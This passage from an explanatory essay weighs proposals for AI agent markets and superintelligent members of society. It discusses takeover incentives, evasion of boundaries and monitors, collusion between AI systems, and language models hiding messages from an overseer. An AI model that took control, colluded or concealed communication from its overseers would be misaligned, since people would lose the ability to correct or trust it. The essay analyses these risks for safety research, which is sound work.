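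Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the model's failed attempts as well. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and readers know little about the thousands it didn't solve. If it often produced convincing but wrong proofs, reviewers should be more suspicious of the proofs OpenAI selected. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences where experts can study the results. One mathematicians' association has instead asked its colleagues to stop working with the company.

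### Medicine, policy and forecasts

Mathematics suits AI systems partly because they can learn from answers that are clearly right or wrong, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* observes. In other fields, a quick check usually covers only part of a claim.

| Claim | What people can check quickly | What takes longer or needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| This theorem is true | Every step, if there is a Lean proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
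| This drug helps patients | The arithmetic, and whether the cited studies exist | Whether patients do better, which needs a trial |
| This tax would reduce poverty | The estimated cost, given certain assumptions | How people would respond, and whether the tax is fair |
| There is a 90 per cent chance of a ceasefire this year | Whether the forecaster's probabilities are consistent | Whether the forecast was any good |

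A clinical trial can take years and cost far more than using an AI system to propose a drug. Like Freivalds' test, a trial lets people judge a treatment without understanding how anyone thought of it, but each trial tests only a few treatments on certain kinds of patient. Policies are even harder to test, because a country can't run the same year both with and without a tax. Researchers can compare regions that adopt a policy at different times, but the regions also differ in other ways.

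Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, but one outcome is little evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose someone gives ten unrelated events a 90 per cent chance each, and only eight happen. Even if those probabilities were exactly right, a result this bad or worse would occur 26 per cent of the time, so it takes many more forecasts to tell poor judgement from bad luck. A good record on questions about next month may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts for 2050, which nobody can score until then.

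## Proposals for networks that include superintelligent systems

No superintelligent system exists, so every proposal and warning below is an argument about how one might behave. The evidence comes from people, markets and present AI systems, and may not apply to a superintelligent one. People can rely on a proof checked in Lean however clever its author is, but nobody could check a superintelligent system's plans, forecasts and advice that way. The network's designers would have to rely on rules, incentives and other AI systems to keep the system honest.

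### Joining an existing civilisation

In *Welcome New Players*, a Foresight Institute book chapter, Mark Miller, Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson argue that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, because it solves problems that none of its members could solve alone. Nobody set its goals. A baker, a bank and a hospital have different goals and only have to agree on how to deal with one another. If every deal is voluntary, both sides expect to gain by their own standards. The chapter proposes admitting AI systems on the same terms, even if they eventually contribute more intelligence than people do.

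The main attraction of these proposals is that nobody has to decide what an AI system should ultimately want, a question people have never settled even for themselves. Trying to build a single AI system to run the world well is also dangerous, because a nuclear power that believed a rival was close to succeeding would have a reason to attack first, even if the project could never have worked.

Each member would get only the access its task requires, like the credential that let Ana's agent read one test result. Programmers call this the principle of least privilege. The chapter compares it to the United States constitution, which gives officials limited powers and has institutions check one another's power. This slows decisions but limits the damage a bad official can do.

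AI members might keep contracts more reliably than people. Alice could program her agent to send Bob her half of a project as soon as his half arrives, and Bob could read the program before agreeing. This works for a short program, but Bob couldn't predict what a language model will do by reading its parameters.

The chapter concludes that nobody needs to worry about what future AI systems want, as long as they can only get it through voluntary cooperation. But voluntary cooperation requires someone to enforce rights, at least the rights to refuse a deal and to keep one's property. The chapter concedes that the arrangement can collapse if one member becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world combined.

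Human institutions have survived ambitious members partly because even a dictator needs thousands of people to carry out orders, whereas a superintelligent system might need only copies of itself. The chapter attributes people's cruelty to animals to the lack of voluntary arrangements between species. A critic could argue instead that a much stronger species had little reason to make such arrangements.

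### A governed market of lesser agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that general ability may first appear in a network of agents rather than in a single system. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent could find a company's filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them, and a fourth assign the work and write the summary. None of them could produce the report alone. The researchers call a network that can handle most intellectual work this way a "patchwork AGI". They expect demand for cheap specialist agents to continue because a leading model costs too much for most routine tasks.

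Developers mostly test agents one at a time, so they might not notice when a network becomes much more capable. OpenAI's mathematical work is mixed evidence that general ability will come from networks of agents. Many agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes proof, but nearly all of the company's later manuscripts came from a single agent each.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a market that resembles SingularityNET's but has much more supervision. Their main measures include:

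| Measure | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Identity | Every agent has an unforgeable identifier linked to its legal owner |
| Entry tests | Agents must resist manipulation and let authorised overseers stop them |
| Deposits | An agent loses money if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently |
| Charges for harm | An agent pays more to add text to a shared database if the text mostly repeats what is there |
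| Circuit breakers | Software slows or stops trading when activity rises suddenly |
| Monitoring | Software looks for groups of agents that are becoming unusually capable together |
| Outside rules | Law and insurance assign responsibility, and regulators limit any group's power |

The strongest argument for this approach is that people may find it easier to regulate dealings between agents, which they can record, than to understand how one very capable system works internally. The safeguards could also catch attacks that others miss. If each of four safeguards misses one attack in ten and they fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. But if all four miss the same attacks, one in ten succeeds, and a superintelligent member would be good at finding such attacks.

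Deposits also become less effective as members get better at avoiding detection. Suppose an agent deposits €1 million and loses both the deposit and whatever it stole if overseers catch it stealing. If they catch half of all thefts, the deposit deters any theft worth less than €1 million, but if they catch one in a hundred, it deters only thefts worth less than about €10,000.

The market would also need a boundary. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether somebody designed them and how easily money, information and actions pass in and out. The default is an open economy that nobody designed. Tomašev and colleagues want a designed one with a guarded boundary, where people approve actions that affect the outside world. Even current systems can get around such a boundary, as the agents on DseWiki did.

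Tomašev and colleagues raise several doubts about their own proposal. Agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve their actions. Safety checks cost money, so unsafe agents could undercut safe ones unless customers pay more for certified agents. Powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take over the central software that runs the market. Many of the measures also don't fully exist yet.

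### Linked services that nobody controls

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) considers what could happen without such a design. She expects AI services to become more capable and more closely linked to search engines, apps and household devices. Users supply data and change their behaviour in response to the services' output, so they become parts of the system too. Schneider thinks one or more of these "global brains" will probably exist within five to ten years, if they don't already. She doesn't claim they would be conscious.

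Each company can test and correct its own product, but no company or government has authority over the combined system. Schneider calls this the megasystem control problem, and compares studying one AI system to trying to explain how a flock moves by studying a single bird.

According to Hammond and colleagues, two simple pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Suppose one program always charges 30 per cent more than its rival and the other 1 per cent less. Each round multiplies the price by about 1.29, so a €50 book costs more than €1 million after 40 rounds. Each rule could make sense to its owner, but neither owner chose the resulting price.

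Anyone could see that the textbook's price was absurd, but in a larger system people might not know which services were involved. A single app can feed data to several networks, some with hidden operators, so it may be impossible to say where any one network ends. Outsiders had similar difficulty tracing the agents on DseWiki.

This is a serious problem for both of the other proposals. Permissions and deposits apply to individual members, but members could all stay within their permissions and still do something harmful together. But Schneider has little direct evidence that linked services will develop goals of their own. Her main example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which teams of AI players stockpiled objects. She also admits that a model's new abilities may only look sudden because people measured the earlier ones badly. People can also control a system that nobody owns. Nobody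 owns a city's traffic, for example, but the authorities can set speed limits and close roads because they can see where the roads are.

### Why a superintelligent member might break the rules

A more basic objection draws on an argument associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. As Schneider summarises it, an AI system that matched human abilities could quickly improve itself into a superintelligence, and people might have only one chance to make sure its goals were compatible with theirs. The objection is that people in a network would have little bargaining power over such a system. People and companies keep agreements partly because others will stop dealing with them if they don't. A system that could do everything people do, faster and more cheaply, would lose very little if people refused to deal with it.

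A superintelligent system wouldn't have to be hostile to try to take control. The Foresight chapter cites Steve Omohundro's suggestion that almost any advanced system would want to keep existing and acquire resources, because both help with nearly any goal. Suppose keeping the rules is worth 10 units to such a system, and an attempt to take control is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. On average, the system does better by keeping the rules only while its chance of success is below 10 per cent. If it becomes more capable and the chance rises to 20 per cent, it does better by breaking them, even though the rules and penalties haven't changed.

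Defenders of voluntary cooperation can reply that each AI system would also have to fear the others. The rules that protect people's property would protect its own, so it would have a reason to punish anyone who broke them. This is a good argument while there are many AI members of similar strength. But the AI systems could keep the rules among themselves and stop applying them to people, as human societies have often done with outsiders.

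Another reply is that developers might train AI systems to value keeping their word, even when breaking it would benefit them. The calculation above would then be incomplete, because it leaves out the value the system places on keeping its word. But safety would again depend on the values of AI systems, which the voluntary approach was supposed to avoid.

### Gains from trade below a living wage

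Foresight Institute also answers the objection with comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 10 reports or produce 100 designs in an hour, while a person can write one report in an hour or produce one design in ten hours. In the time the system takes to write a report, it could produce 10 designs. If it instead trades the person one design for a report, it ends up with 9 more designs. The person could have produced only a tenth of a design in the hour spent on the report, so both gain.

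The principle compares trading with not trading, and does not guarantee that either party earns enough to live on. If anyone can hire another copy of the AI system at a fixed price per hour, customers will pay a person no more for a report than it would cost to have a copy write it.

| Price of an hour of the AI system | Highest price for a person's report | Highest pay for a ten-hour day |
|---|---|---|
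| €100 | €10 | €100 |
| €20 | €2 | €20 |
| €5 | €0.50 | €5 |

If food and housing cost €20 a day, a person can't live on this work once the system costs less than €20 an hour. Selling reports for €5 still leaves the person better off than earning nothing. Society as a whole could also be far richer. If output per person rose from €150 to €15,000 a day while the person's pay fell from €100 to €5, that pay would fall from 67 per cent of output per person to 0.03 per cent.

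These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends mostly on how cheaply companies can run more copies of the system. If computing power stays scarce and has other valuable uses, an hour of the system might cost €1,000, and the person could earn up to €1,000 a day. Customers may also prefer a human teacher or judge even when an AI system is cheaper. Cheap AI labour would make many goods cheaper, but food and housing need land and energy, which AI companies might outbid people for.

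People who own enough land or shares in AI companies could live well without wages. But comparative advantage doesn't protect that property. It explains why a powerful member would rather trade than do nothing, but not why it would rather trade than take the land. The reply therefore works only if something else makes the member respect people's rights.

### How much a biased adviser can tell people

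A superintelligent member could keep every agreement and still have great influence as an adviser. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of advice from someone who knows more than the listener but wants something different. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use a simple version. An unknown number $\omega$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser knows it and sends a message, and the listener then chooses an action $a$. Their payoffs are

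$$U_{\text{listener}} = -(a-\omega)^2, \qquad U_{\text{adviser}} = -(a-\omega-b)^2$$

The listener wants $a$ to equal $\omega$, and the adviser wants $a$ to be higher than $\omega$ by $b$, the adviser's bias. Say a city asks an AI system what share of its electricity should go to data centres. The system knows the best share for the city but wants a share 5 percentage points higher, so $b$ is 1/20.

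The city can't simply believe an exact figure. If the best share is 40 per cent, the system will say 45. Once the city learns to subtract 5, the system will say 50, and so on. A vague answer can be believable, because the system would have to jump to a different range to exaggerate even slightly.

To find the ranges, take a case exactly on the border $t_j$ between two of them. The adviser must be equally happy with either message there. The city responds to each message with the middle of its range, so the adviser's preferred action must be halfway between the two middles:

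$$t_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2} + \frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1}-t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b$$

Each range must therefore be $4b$ longer than the one before. With a bias of 1/20, that is 0.2. If the shortest of three ranges has length $x$, then $x + (x+0.2) + (x+0.4) = 1$, so $x$ is 2/15, or about 0.13. Four ranges would not fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2. The adviser can send at most three distinguishable messages:

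| Message | Best share for the city | Share the city chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–13% | 7% |
| Middle | 13–47% | 30% |
| High | 47–100% | 73% |

If the best share is 10 per cent, the system prefers 15. The message "low" leads to a share of 7 per cent and "middle" to 30, so the system does best to say "low", which is true. The three messages still reduce the city's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 29 percentage points to 13.

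With a bias of 1/4, the second range would have to be a full unit longer than the first, which leaves no room for two ranges. The adviser therefore can't tell the city anything useful at that bias or any larger one, and the city does best to ignore the adviser and choose 50 per cent. Making the adviser more intelligent doesn't help, because the adviser in the model already knows the answer perfectly.

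### Where the model may not fit AI

The city in the example knows exactly how biased its adviser is, but people might not know a superintelligent system's goals, or even whether those goals favor a higher or a lower number. They would then have trouble interpreting even a vague answer.

Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. It assumes that nobody can check what the adviser says, but an AI system could support some claims with a formal proof or a test that people can run. *Verification Required* (2026) describes an experiment in which a listener can pay to check some of the sender's claims. The model also covers only a single question. A city that asks many questions can compare the answers with what happens, so the adviser has a reason to protect its reputation. But a patient system could build a good reputation to exploit it later.

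The theory also assumes that the adviser says whatever serves it best. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this by giving eight language models the number, the bias and the payoffs. The models usually reported the number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Anyone who notices the pattern can subtract the bias to recover the number, so the models revealed far more than the theory allows for a self-interested adviser.

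Inability alone doesn't explain the models' honesty. When the researchers told them how many ranges to use, the four more advanced models stated a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, while the other four almost never did. But the listener in this experiment was a statistical program that had learned from each model's messages. Being vague would have left the adviser worse off, so the results don't show how the models would behave if vagueness helped them.

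### AI systems that out-argue experts

The Crawford–Sobel model assumes that people may learn little from a biased adviser but are never easier to mislead because the adviser argues well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that second assumption. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policy. The researchers measured how far each conversation moved people towards the position the persuader had to defend, compared with an unrelated chat.

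| Persuader | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

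Speed and length explain much of the difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people were very poor at detecting when their partner was making things up.

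A network could limit how much its AI members write to people who are about to make a decision. This would also slow useful advice, and it might not be enough for a superintelligent system, which could find better arguments as well as more of them.

The experiments involved strangers writing to online survey participants, and the donations were small. The participants also did not know whether their partner was an AI system, though other research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A short-lived effect could still influence a vote or get a dangerous action approved.

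### AI members that side with one another

Most of these proposals rely on AI members to restrain one another, as do some methods for supervising AI, such as debate. All of them fail if the systems collude. Suppose a system can earn €10 million by reporting another's theft, or €3 million a year by staying silent and taking a share. It earns more by staying silent if the arrangement lasts four years, and a system that expects to run for decades can easily wait that long.

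Hammond and colleagues review evidence that much simpler programs already behave in ways that look like collusion. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Where two competing stations both used them, the algorithms could learn that undercutting a rival only starts a price war. Margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28 per cent after adoption, and researchers inferred collusion from this. An algorithm that learns from profits may reach such an outcome without anyone intending it and without sending its rival a message.

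Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text. In one experiment, a model had to pass a secret to another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent, while the much older GPT-2 couldn't do it. Models did better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. This weakens the case for regulating a market by watching its agents' dealings, because a complete record of messages may not reveal what they mean. An overseer could reword every message before passing it on, but some hidden signals might survive.

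Copies of one system might be able to cooperate without exchanging messages, because each could reason that the others will probably make the same choice it does. Hammond and colleagues discuss this as a way for similar agents to avoid conflict, but it could equally help them cooperate against people. Using systems from different developers would make such reasoning less reliable.

Similar systems don't always take one another's side, however. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, some agents refused to cheat and warned the others, although all of them ran the same model. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that most research on AI collusion was speculative or used simple settings. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published their report, still wants to fund basic work on the subject. The foundation's *Collusion* asks how the number of agents, their similarity and their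 means of communication affect the risk, and warns that it will be hard to design experiments whose results apply to much more advanced systems.
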